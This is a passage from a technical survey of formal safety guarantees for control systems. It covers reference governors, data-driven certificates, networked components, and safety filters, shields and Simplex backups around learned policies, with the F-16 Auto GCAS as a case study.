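Safety does not depend on this exchange. The tracking layer contains a reference governor, which replaces the planner's reference with a filtered one, v. Let V be a Lyapunov function of the tracking error, and let Γ(v) be a bound such that no constraint is violated while V ≤ Γ(v). The governor moves v at a speed proportional to the margin Γ(v) − V, so v stops when the margin reaches zero. V then falls, because the design requires the tracker to overcome the worst disturbance at that level. The set V ≤ Γ(v) is therefore invariant whatever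 the planner sends. If the planner's optimisation has no solution, the planner repeats the previous reference, which keeps the plant safe but suspends progress.

The governor changes the reference instead of the input because a correction to the input would also change how the plant tracks its reference. The planner's predictions depend on that tracking behaviour, and so does its contract.

Progress toward the goal depends on both layers. In each period, the planner's optimal cost decreases by an amount that grows with the distance from the goal, while prediction errors can increase it by at most a constant times ε. Far from the goal, the decrease exceeds this increase, so the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the goal. The published proof bounds the distance only at the sampling instants, but the specification also requires the state to stay near the goal between them. Closing this gap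 requires a bound on how far the state can move within one period.

The framework also requires Tₛ to be at least as long as the tracker takes to settle after a change of reference. Takayama and colleagues give a formula for the settling time, so an engineer can check this condition rather than justify the layers by assuming that the lower one is "much faster", as control engineers often do.

### The battery and the supercapacitor

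The case study simulates a battery and a supercapacitor on a shared 400-volt bus. The supercapacitor absorbs fast disturbances while the battery charges to a target. The voltage must stay between 380 and 420 V and the supercapacitor's current within ±12 A. The planner acts every 0.5 seconds with a 10-second horizon. A known load ramps up to 5 A within 0.3 seconds, with an added oscillation, and an unknown disturbance changes the supercapacitor's current by up to 3 A per second.

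The voltage started at 400.3 V and stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 V. V peaked at 5.73, while Γ never fell below 12.1. The battery reached its target of 5 ampere-seconds after about 3.8 seconds. This was a fairly easy test for the governor, because the controller is given the load and cancels its effect in advance.

The formula gives a settling time of 0.43 seconds, which meets the timing condition with a 13 per cent margin. In the simulation, the error settled after about 0.23 seconds. Takayama and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is conservative and leave a tighter one to future work.

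The figure is too optimistic in another respect. The formula contains an overshoot factor, which limits how much an error can grow before it decays. Takayama and colleagues fitted this factor to a simulated run and obtained 29.2. For the published controller gains, a factor valid for every initial error is about 70. Using this larger factor raises the settling time to 0.48 seconds, so the condition still holds, but with a margin of only about 5 per cent. The formula also certifies a much looser tolerance than the tracker's contract requires. With the fitted factor, it limits the combined error in voltage and its rate of change to 4.82, while the contract requires a voltage error of at most 0.013 V. Only the simulations show that the error becomes this small within one period.

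The planner predicts the battery's charge to within about 0.06 ampere-seconds per period, but the supercapacitor's only to within 1.75. Limits on the supercapacitor's charge are therefore soft, and the tracking layer does not enforce them. In the model, the current a supercapacitor can deliver does not depend on its charge, so the safety proof would apply even to an empty one. A real installation would need hard limits on the charge or a model in which the available current depends on it.

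### What category theory adds

Capucci and Myers use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, to state assume-guarantee reasoning once for many kinds of system. They treat the wiring between components as the same kind of mathematical object as a component. A single rule then combines a proof about the wiring with proofs about the components, whether the components are finite machines or differential equations. Another rule carries a guarantee from a simplified model back to the detailed one. The British research agency ARIA funded the work.

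For Lyapunov functions, Capucci and Myers replace yes-or-no statements with numbers. Each component's function decays at some rate, and connecting the component to its neighbours uses up part of that decay. They call the part used up slack. Slacks add up as the system grows, and the system stays stable as long as some decay remains. Their worked example is the known result that stable systems connected in series are stable again. They give no algorithm for finding the functions and leave practical implementation to future work, so this line of research has produced theorems but not yet any controllers.

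*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (Ahmad and Leahy, 2026) studies controllers that run one after another. A differential inclusion gives a set of possible velocities at each state, which suits plants whose dynamics jump. A monad is, roughly, a consistent rule for chaining steps, which here means starting each controller where the last one stopped. If every controller keeps its trajectories in the same safe set, the chained trajectories also stay in that set.

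Switching between controllers may be unsafe if each controller has its own safe set. Suppose x′ = u with |u| ≤ 1, where one controller keeps x ≥ 0 and the next keeps x ≤ 1. From x = 0.5, the first controller may apply u = 1 for two seconds and hand over at x = 2.5, where x ≤ 1 is already violated.

Ahmad and Leahy's remedy does yield controllers. They combine the control barrier functions h₁, …, hₖ of all the phases into a smooth minimum,

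h = −ε ln(e^(−h₁/ε) + … + e^(−hₖ/ε)) − ε ln k,

and every controller keeps h ≥ 0. The smooth minimum was already known. The categorical part explains why sharing it works, and the final term adds a safety margin.

Tests of the method used 3,000 random simulated tasks for a wheeled-robot model, each with two to six phases and two to five barriers. All runs with the shared function were safe. When each phase enforced only its own barrier, fewer than 10 per cent of the six-phase runs were safe. Enforcing all the barriers as separate constraints worked better, but only 58 per cent of runs with five barriers and six phases were safe. This was because sometimes no input satisfied every constraint, and the program used the unfiltered controller instead.

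The theorem behind the shared function assumes that a suitable input exists at every state. Ahmad and Leahy monitored this assumption in the runs but did not prove it. The theorem applies to continuous time, but the simulated controllers update every 0.02 seconds and rely on the margin to cover the time between updates. Ahmad and Leahy have not yet derived how large that margin must be. They plan hardware tests on a four-legged robot.

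## Guarantees from data when the model is unknown

Nearly all the proofs so far start from a known function f. For an old machine with worn parts, or a purchased component whose maker keeps the design secret, engineers may have only recordings of what the plant did. Since recordings cover only finitely many states and a guarantee has to cover every state, any method that starts from recordings needs a further assumption about the states that were not recorded.

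### The indirect and the direct route

The indirect route identifies a model from the data, bounds the model mismatch and adds this bound to the disturbance set D. All the earlier methods then apply. Suppose an engineer estimates the growth factor of the fast unit as 1.2 and can show that the true factor lies between 1.18 and 1.22. The mismatch is then at most 0.02 on |x₂| ≤ 1, which raises the worst-case shift from 0.1 to 0.12. The largest set in which a controller can provably keep the unit shrinks from |x₂| ≤ 1 to |x₂| ≤ 0.9.

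The hard part is showing that the true factor lies in that range. Samari and colleagues write that the mismatch remains difficult to quantify, and that identification works mainly for linear systems and some special nonlinear ones. For ten Voorde's cart and Zhou's platoon, the only evidence about the mismatch came from measurements.

The direct route applies the proof's conditions to the data without first identifying a model. Checking whether B(x⁺) ≤ B(x) at a recorded state requires only the recorded next state, x⁺. The same data can sometimes support either route. Akbarzadeh, Samari and colleagues (2025), in *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks*, take the direct route but note that least squares could identify their components' matrices from noise-free data.

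### Independent samples

The scenario approach assumes nothing about the form of f. It expresses the certificate's conditions as a single inequality, h(x, θ) ≤ 0 for every state x, where θ contains the certificate's unknown coefficients. A program draws N states xᵢ independently from some distribution, runs the plant for one tick from each, and finds the θ that gives the smallest μ for which h(xᵢ, θ) ≤ μ at every sample. If μ ≤ 0, the certificate satisfies its conditions at all the samples.

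The theorem concerns the states that nobody sampled. Let d be the number of unknowns, including μ (a count here, not a disturbance), and let h be convex in θ. If

Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

then with confidence at least 1 − β, a new state drawn from the same distribution violates h(x, θ) ≤ μ with probability at most ε. Samari and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition,

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

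For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this is 200 × (13.816 + 10) = 4,763.1, so 4,764 samples are enough. With the exact sum, only about 3,260 are needed.

So few samples suffice because at most d of them determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. A new sample can violate the solution only if it would be one of the at most d samples that determine the solution for all N + 1. On average, this happens with probability at most d/(N + 1), or 0.2 per cent in the example.

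Raising the confidence by lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ adds only 1,842 samples, while lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the total by a hundred. The number of state variables affects the number of samples only through the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,001 in ten, so going from two variables to ten raises the requirement from about 6,000 samples to about 203,000.

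The problem must be convex, which rules out neural certificates and usually also a joint search for certificate and controller. The samples must be independent, so each one needs its own run of the plant. According to Akbarzadeh and colleagues, this typically requires millions of trajectories. The plant also has to be started in every sampled state, including states close to danger, so the approach suits simulators better than hardware.

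### What ε measures

ε limits a share of sampled states, not a share of runs (see the first section). Suppose a delivery robot has a certificate with ε = 0.01, based on positions drawn evenly from the whole floor. If a doorway takes up 0.5% of the floor, the certificate's conditions could fail everywhere in it without contradicting the theorem, even though every delivery passes through it.

A violation does not always lead to an accident, however, because B may rise at one tick and fall at the next without the robot touching anything. So ε is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of an accident.

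An engineer can bound the probability of an accident during a run by sampling whole runs instead of states. If a controller fixed beforehand completes 1,375 independent runs without an accident, its accident probability per run is at most 0.01, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The bound applies only to runs of the same length, with starting states and disturbances drawn from the same distribution.

### Lipschitz bounds over a grid

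A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose h has this property in x and every state lies within ϱ of some sample. Solve the same program as before. If the result satisfies

μ + Lϱ ≤ 0,

then h(x, θ) ≤ 0 at every state. The proof is short: h is at most μ at the nearest sample and can rise by at most Lϱ on the way from there.

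For a plant without randomness, sampled on a grid, this guarantee involves neither ε nor β. If the samples are random, the guarantee still rules out violations everywhere, but only with a stated confidence, because the samples might by chance leave a gap. In both cases, the engineer must solve the program to find out whether the data were sufficient.

The drawback is the number of samples required. Suppose the conditions hold at the samples with a margin of 0.1, L is 1.2, and each state variable has a range of width 2. Then ϱ can be at most 0.083, which requires 289 samples in two dimensions and 331,776 in four. Each axis needs more cells as dimensions are added, because the corners of a cell of a given width get further from its centre. Overestimating L tenfold as a precaution multiplies the four-dimensional count by 10,000.

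The same reasoning can produce a finite abstraction without equations. The fast unit has 20 cells and seven inputs, so a program would run 140 experiments, starting the plant at the centre of each cell under each input. It would then enlarge each result by a growth bound, which someone still has to supply.

A k-inductive certificate requires an even finer grid because its conditions contain f applied k times. If one tick can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2, ten ticks can stretch them by a factor of about 6.2.

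### One trajectory and a known form

When engineers know the form of the equations, a single recording can be enough. Take a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu with n state variables and m inputs, where A and B are unknown. Record T ticks and put the states, inputs and next states into the columns of matrices X, U and X⁺. The data are rich enough if X and U, stacked on top of each other, have rank n + m, which requires at least n + m ticks. Then for every feedback gain K there is a matrix G with XG = I and UG = K, and under u = Kx the closed loop is

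x⁺ = X⁺G x.

Multiplying X⁺ = AX + BU by G gives X⁺G = A + BK, so a certificate for X⁺G is also a certificate for the plant.

Two ticks of data suffice for the fast unit if nothing disturbs it. From a state of 0.5, zero input leads to 0.6, and an input of −0.3 then leads to 0.42. For the controller u₂ = −0.8x₂, the two equations for G give −1.2 and 2.667. The closed-loop factor is 0.6 × (−1.2) + 0.42 × 2.667 = 0.4, the same value as before, although the calculation does not use the coefficient 1.2 from the unit's equation. If the second input had also been zero, the rank condition would have failed, because the actuator's strength could not be determined from the data.

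If disturbances of up to 0.05 acted during the recording, the factor could differ from 0.4 by up to 0.05 × (1.2 + 2.667) ≈ 0.19, so the proof must hold for every factor between 0.21 and 0.59.

For polynomial plants, a list of monomials such as x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ replaces the state, and the recording needs at least one more sample than there are monomials. The table compares the three requirements. The scenario row uses a certificate of degree 4 with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the grid row uses the margin and constant above, and the last row gives the minimum for a plant of degree 3.

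| State variables | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 5,964 | 16,964 | 44,964 | 203,164 |
| Lipschitz grid | 289 | 331,776 | 729 million | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| One trajectory, known degree | 10 | 35 | 84 | 286 |

Monotonicity also reduces the amount of data needed, as in the neural certificates for monotone plants described earlier. These certificates need no Lipschitz constant, so looking k ticks ahead only requires running the simulator for longer. A Lipschitz constant compounded over the 50,000 ticks of the traffic example would be useless unless the dynamics contract.

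Data can refute these structural assumptions but cannot confirm them. An assumed value of L is too small if the slope between two samples exceeds it, and the system is not monotone if two ordered states have successors that are out of order. If no polynomial of the assumed degree fits the recording to within the noise bound, the degree or the bound is wrong. The rank condition cannot reveal a wrong assumption in this way, because it tests only whether the experiment was varied enough.

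### Conformal prediction and the controller's effect on its own data

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one. Suppose an engineer collects 99 runs and records the largest prediction error in each. The bound is the 95th smallest of these errors. If the next run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any rank, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 95 per cent. The predictor can be a neural network of any quality, but a poor one produces a wide bound. The example uses one error per run because time steps within a run depend on each other.

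Samari and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and new cases. If a tenth of runs take place in fog, a bound that holds in every clear run but only half the foggy ones still holds in 95 per cent of runs. Other variants give a guarantee for the particular calibration set, with a separate confidence level, much like the scenario theorem.

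A controller that uses the bound can invalidate it. Suppose the predictor for the fast unit omits the term 0.1x₂², and the engineer calibrates it under a cautious controller that keeps |x₂| ≤ 0.5. No error exceeds 0.025, so neither does the bound. A new controller designed with this bound runs the unit at x₂ = 0.9, where the error is 0.081, so coverage falls to zero. The calibration was correct, but the new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones because the controller determines which states the unit visits.

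Recalibrating widens the bound, which may change the controller's behaviour again. The engineer can stop this cycle by freezing the controller, including the bound it uses, and then testing it on fresh runs. A plant that changes after deployment also violates exchangeability.

### Networks with thousands of unknown components

Akbarzadeh and colleagues combine the single-trajectory method with a small-gain condition for networks whose components follow polynomial equations with unknown coefficients. For each component, an optimisation program uses one noisy recording to find a quadratic certificate Bᵢ and a local controller together. The conditions must hold for every noise signal within a known bound. The table shows some of the simulated networks. The Lorenz and Lu systems are chaotic models with three variables.

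| Components | Connections | Number | State variables in total | Samples per component | Time per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | all to all | 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 | 10.5 seconds |
| Spacecraft | line | 2,000 | 6,000 | 14 | 7.9 seconds |
| Lu | star | 2,000 | 6,000 | 11 | 4.3 seconds |
| Three related types | line | 900 | 1,800 | 20 | 3.1 seconds |

The method assumes that the list of monomials contains every term in the true equations, that the noise stays within its bound, and that the couplings between components are known. The couplings are also weak; in the Lorenz network, each component receives the sum of the others' states multiplied by 0.00002. The conditions do not limit the inputs, and one spacecraft controller multiplies a state variable by nearly 20,000. The components in the last row differ only in their coefficients, which is the mildest kind of heterogeneity.

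Under the theorem's definition, the network is unsafe only when all components are in their unsafe regions at once, so 999 of 1,000 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The published numbers support a stronger claim, at least for the Lorenz network. Every Bᵢ starts at or below 478.71. If one reaches that level while the others are at or below it, the component's own decay lowers its Bᵢ at a rate of about 474, while all its neighbours together raise it at a rate below 0.1. So no Bᵢ can exceed 478.71, and each component stays out of its own unsafe region, where Bᵢ is at least 490.16.

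The number of components may also be unknown, as with cars that join and leave a road. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei, 2025) models this case as an infinite network and verifies it without knowledge of which components influence which. The method uses Lipschitz bounds and dissipativity, with data for each component and the signals it receives. In the paper's example, room temperatures start between 10 and 11 °C and must avoid 12 to 13 °C. All rooms are identical, and 12,000 sample pairs cover one room.

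The topology can stay unknown because the method bounds the neighbours' influence by its worst value over all permitted signals. When all components are identical, this means proving that each one is safe whatever its neighbours do within those limits. The network's infinite size then adds no difficulty, but the method cannot take advantage of neighbours that help each other.

Zaker and colleagues also estimate the Lipschitz constants from data. The steepest slope in a finite sample is only a lower bound on the true constant, so their "correctness guarantee" still depends on an assumption about the plant. For the rooms, this assumption has a wide margin. By the published figures, the proof would still hold if a small change in a room's temperature or in its neighbours' signal had 25 times as large an effect one tick later. The setup also assumes that every room stays between 10 and 13 °C.

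Verifying monotone components from data does not require Lipschitz constants. In *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) divide each component's states and incoming signals into cells. One query at the top corners of a state cell and a signal cell covers every combination inside them. A component with one state variable and one incoming signal, each divided into 20 cells, takes 400 queries. A dissipativity condition then combines the local certificates, which are small monotone neural networks. This step requires knowing how the components are connected.

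Only the components have to be monotone, so the network may contain negative feedback. Alavi and colleagues prove that a plant can be rewritten as a network of monotone components if the effect of each variable on every other variable never changes sign. But their construction gives every component as many incoming signals as the plant has variables. With ten variables and 20 cells per signal, each component needs about 10¹³ queries, as many as the joint grid had cells.

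Here too, the network counts as unsafe only if all components are unsafe at the same time. In the first example, two components start between 0 and 1, and the unsafe set is the square where both lie between 3 and 4, so the state (1, 3.9) counts as safe. An engineer could protect each component separately by repeating the proof with an unsafe set that restricts only that component. This gets harder as the network grows, because the unsafe component's certificate must outweigh the slack in all the others.

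## Safety filters and fallback controllers around an AI policy

A neural controller needs a new certificate check after every round of training. This is impractical for a policy that reads camera images, has billions of weights or changes every week. Engineers can instead leave the policy unverified and put a small verified layer, called a safety filter, between the policy and the actuators. The filter passes on each input the policy proposes unless that input could break the specification, in which case the filter substitutes another.

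### Why the policy drops out of the proof

The filter needs a set S of states and, for each state x in S, a nonempty set P(x) of permitted inputs, each of which keeps the next state in S whatever the disturbance. If the policy proposes an input in P(x), the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter applies an input from P(x) instead. By induction over the ticks, a plant that starts in S stays there, so S is an invariant set. The sets P(x) form a control envelope like those that Hellwig and colleagues computed.

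This argument does not depend on the proposal, so the guarantee holds for every policy, every initial state in S and every sequence of disturbances. The policy may be random, have memory or even be designed to cause a crash.

For the fast unit of the small plant, again with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |u₂| ≤ 0.3, S can be the whole safe range |x₂| ≤ 1. The next state is at most 1.2x₂ + 0.1 + u₂, so for positive x₂ the filter permits

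u₂ ≤ 0.9 − 1.2x₂.

At x₂ = 0.9, any input above −0.18 could take the unit out of the safe set, so the filter changes a proposed +0.1 to −0.18. At x₂ = 0.5, the filter's limit equals the actuator's own limit of 0.3, so the filter changes nothing. The slow store keeps |x₁| ≤ 1 as long as |x₂| ≤ 1, so filtering this one input protects both components.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that verifying the filter does not get harder as the policy becomes more complex, and that the filter does not need to be verified again when the policy changes. They also warn that a filter does not replace the need for some confidence in the policy itself.

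### Switching to a verified backup

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup controller does not have to do the AI policy's job. For example, a delivery robot's backup may simply stop the robot.

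For the fast unit, the backup can be the verified controller u₂ = −0.8x₂, clipped to ±0.3. At each tick, the decision module computes the worst state that the AI policy's proposed input could lead to. If that state is still in the backup's invariant set, the module accepts the proposal. At x₂ = 0.9, a proposal of +0.1 could lead to 1.28, which is outside the set, so the backup applies −0.3 instead.

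The module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. If the actuator limit were 0.2, the invariant set would be |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and a module that waited until x₂ = 0.9 would switch too late. Even if the backup applied the full −0.2, the unit could reach 0.98 at the next tick and 1.08 at the one after.

When the invariant set is too hard to compute in advance, the module can simulate the backup from the current state and check that it safely reaches a small set already known to be invariant. Hobbs and colleagues call this the implicit approach. It needs less work offline but depends on an accurate simulation, and errors grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. The module also checks only finitely many points along the trajectory, so it does not strictly prove safety between them.

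The remaining design choice is when to return control to the policy. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the traditional Simplex architecture never does. The paper's version retrains the neural controller after an unsafe proposal and then returns control to it. If the module returns control as soon as the proposal is safe again, the input can chatter. For example, if the policy keeps proposing +0.1 from x₂ = 0.9, with no disturbance and x₁ = 0, the input jumps between −0.3 and +0.1, and the policy's proposal is applied every second or third tick. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition holds.

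### Shields from a finite game

A shield gets its permitted inputs from the solution to the finite game described earlier, which is a table of safe inputs for each cell. The policy may choose any input in the row for the current cell. With cells of width 0.1 and inputs in steps of 0.1, the row for [0.8, 0.9] permits −0.2 and −0.3, so if the policy chooses +0.1 at x₂ = 0.9, the shield changes it to −0.2.

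The table also blocks some safe inputs. At x₂ = 0.52, the exact limit is 0.276, but the row for [0.5, 0.6] must be safe for the whole cell, so it permits at most +0.1. Like other grid methods, a shield can handle discrete modes and temporal logic but is limited by the number of cells.

### Filters based on control barrier functions

A barrier-function filter looks for the permitted input closest to the policy's proposal û at each tick:

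minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to h(f(x, u, d)) ≥ αh(x) for every d in D,

with u within the actuator limits. For the fast unit with h = 1 − |x₂| and α = 0, the solution at x₂ = 0.9 is −0.18. With α = 0.8 it is −0.26, and the filter already intervenes at x₂ = 0.5, as calculated earlier.

For many continuous-time plants, this problem is a quadratic program. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the solution in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, because standard solvers can be too slow for controllers that run at very high frequencies. For the fast unit with α = 0 and positive x₂, the formula gives the smaller of û and 0.9 − 1.2x₂.

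Making the smallest correction at each tick may not give the smallest total correction. Suppose the policy proposes zero input from x₂ = 0.9, again with no disturbance and x₁ = 0. The filter with α = 0 applies −0.18, which holds the unit at 0.9, so it must repeat the correction at every tick. Applying −0.3 for five ticks and a small correction at the sixth would bring the unit to zero. These corrections total 1.51 in magnitude, less than the total of the minimal corrections over nine ticks.

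In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb and Spiller (2026) train a network to estimate the future cost of interventions and use it to choose among the safe inputs. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so an inaccurate network can cause more intervention than necessary but cannot make the filter unsafe. In simulated collision avoidance from 100 new starting points, their filter reduced the average total intervention by about half.

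When the optimisation has no solution because h is not a valid control barrier function, programs often loosen the constraint, which keeps the controller running but removes the safety guarantee.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter needs only a small invariant set, called the terminal set, and a model for planning ahead. At each tick it checks whether, after the proposed input, some backup plan would still take the plant safely into the terminal set within N ticks. If so, it applies the proposed input and stores the plan. If not, it applies the input nearest to the proposed one that has such a plan, or follows the stored plan if it can't find one in time. The filter always has a safe option because a plan that was valid one tick ago still works, and a known controller takes over in the terminal set.

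For the fast unit, the terminal set can be |x₂| ≤ 0.25. The plan must be a feedback rule, such as u₂ = −1.2x₂ clipped to ±0.3, because no fixed schedule of inputs keeps this unit safe. At x₂ = 0.9, the filter changes an input of +0.1 to −0.20 with a horizon of N = 20, and to −0.26 with N = 12. With N = 10, no plan exists at this state because the unit might not return to the terminal set in time. A shorter horizon therefore takes less computation but shrinks the region in which the policy can operate.

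*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) adds run-time checks of this kind to Simplex, so nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks running under these checks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

| Design | What it needs | When it acts | +0.1 at x₂ = 0.9 becomes | Typical failure |
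|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | a verified backup and its invariant set | when the proposal could lead out of that set | −0.3 | late switching, chatter |
| Shield | a finite model and a solved game | when the table lacks the proposal | −0.2 | too many cells, or cells too coarse |
| Barrier-function filter | a valid function h | earlier or later, depending on α | −0.18 (α = 0) | no solution at some states |
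| Predictive filter | a model, a terminal set and fast optimisation | when no backup plan would remain | −0.20 (N = 20) | short horizon, late solver |

All four need accurate state information and a sound bound on model error, and they must run on time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes systems in which a faster protection layer checks a slow policy's proposals, including whether they are still recent enough to use.

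### Experiments with learned policies

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows on a simulated cart-pole that a filter can prevent safety violations with little loss of performance. Without a filter, the policy violated the safety limit in 23 per cent of time steps. With a barrier-function filter, the rate was 0.000 and the average return was practically the same, 88.6 compared with 88.5. Penalising violations during training instead left the rate at 21.8 per cent and reduced the return to 54.4. The evaluation used a small sample of three training runs with ten episodes each. A policy that violated the limit in one episode out of ten would still have a 4 per cent chance of completing all thirty without a violation.

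Filters for policies that use images depend on learned models. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested a barrier-function filter on a robot arm and on a driving policy deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Without a filter, the driving policy avoided collisions in only 41 per cent of simulated runs. The barrier-function filter changed the driving policy's actions by 45 per cent less on average than a corresponding filter that switches at the boundary. It predicts the future with a network trained on recorded data, so its safety has been measured in tests but not proved.

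Training can also reduce how much a policy depends on a filter. For automated vehicles, *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) used a barrier function to guide learning and then computed how strongly a filter would have corrected the policy. The best policy scored 1.3 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent for the policy trained with a rule based on distance and 1.9 per cent for the one trained with a rule based on time to collision.

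### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

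Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as an implicit, latched Simplex system with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system takes over and keeps control until the aircraft is clear. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull.

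To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting rule, an activation is not a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a recovery without scraping the ground. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off.

The US Air Force fielded Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014 and, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), on the F-35 in 2019. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy is set to begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

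The general argument for backup trajectories is a theorem about a model of the aircraft and terrain, so the evidence for the real aircraft comes from tests and service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before fielding. If all 1,600 succeeded and real emergencies had the same distribution as the tests, the bound for whole runs in the previous section would limit the probability of failure to about 0.9 per cent, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a controllable F-16 flies into the ground.

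Auto GCAS also deliberately leaves some situations uncovered. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. The system therefore must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. This helped to win pilots' trust, but it means that a guarantee for every possible policy would not apply to Auto GCAS, even with a perfect model.

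### Deadlock and lost performance

A filter that enforces only safety can stop the plant from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot's policy always steers it straight toward a goal directly behind a round pillar. At the minimum distance from the pillar, the permitted velocity closest to the one the policy proposes is zero, so the robot stops there permanently while still meeting the safety specification.

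A filter can enforce progress if the task has a deadline. Solving the reachability game described earlier gives the cells from which the plant can reach its target within k ticks. With k ticks left, a shield can allow only inputs that keep the target reachable within the remaining k − 1 ticks. The policy has less freedom as the deadline approaches, and the plant must start in a cell from which it can reach the target in time.

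The policy can also learn to go around obstacles. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies robot policies that turn images and instructions into actions. A filter can push such a policy into states that were rare in its training data, where it performs badly. Braking along the planned path avoids this but cannot get the robot past an obstacle in the way. The paper therefore trains the policy on demonstrations that complete the task along different paths.

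A filter need not permanently limit what a policy can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter, without any knowledge of it, can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. This can be true only if the filter permits everything the best safe policy would do, and the shield that blocks +0.2 at x₂ = 0.52 may not. The result also covers only long-run performance, not how much training is needed to reach it.

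Filters can also help during training. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a driving policy trained without a filter still hit obstacles in 47 per cent of episodes after 60,000 episodes, while one trained with a filter hardly ever did and collected 28 per cent more reward. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), policies trained with a predictive filter learned faster and chattered less.

### Conflicts between unlike agents

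Safety filters that are individually correct can still fail together if their assumptions do not match. Suppose a truck follows a car, both at 25 m/s. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 39 metres, but the truck can brake at only 4 m/s² and needs 78 metres. If the truck's filter assumes that the vehicle in front brakes no harder than the truck can, it may permit a gap of a few metres. When the car's filter brakes fully for an obstacle, the truck hits the car, even though both filters worked as their proofs require.

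A contract resolves the conflict. Either the truck assumes that the car may brake at up to 8 m/s² and keeps at least 39 metres more distance, or the car guarantees gentler braking and keeps more distance from whatever is ahead of it. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds such contracts to Simplex by deriving each component's switching rule from that component's assumptions about its surroundings.

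### Policies that exploit or rely on the filter

The proof covers hostile policies, so a policy can cause a violation despite a sound filter only through something the proof leaves out. For example, the filter's model may omit the term 0.1x₂², as the predictor in the previous section did. At x₂ = 0.9, the permitted input of −0.18 can then lead to 1.08. If training rewards a policy for running the unit close to its limit, the policy will spend most of its time where this error matters. Filter tests should therefore include policies trained to cause violations.

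A policy may also come to depend on the filter. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play the computer game Snake. When the shield was removed after 270,000 training episodes, the agent trained without a shield outperformed all those trained with one. Even agents penalized 100 points for each blocked action did not fully learn to avoid collisions. With the shield on, all the agents did about equally well and none lost through a collision.

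*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports a more favourable result. Agents that gradually lost their shield during training still committed some violations, but considerably fewer than agents that never had one. The effect of removing a shield seems to depend on the task and on how training ends, so a policy's behaviour with a filter is poor evidence of how it would behave without one.

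### Checking a neural certificate while the plant runs

A barrier-function filter may use a neural certificate that is too large to verify over the whole state space. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check the certificate during operation, and only in the region the plant could reach soon. They treat the policy as a black box and need only a model of the plant and the limits on its inputs.

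Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time that a fail-safe controller needs. At each observation, the monitor:

1. computes a region that contains every state the plant could reach within 2ε + h;
2. checks whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region;
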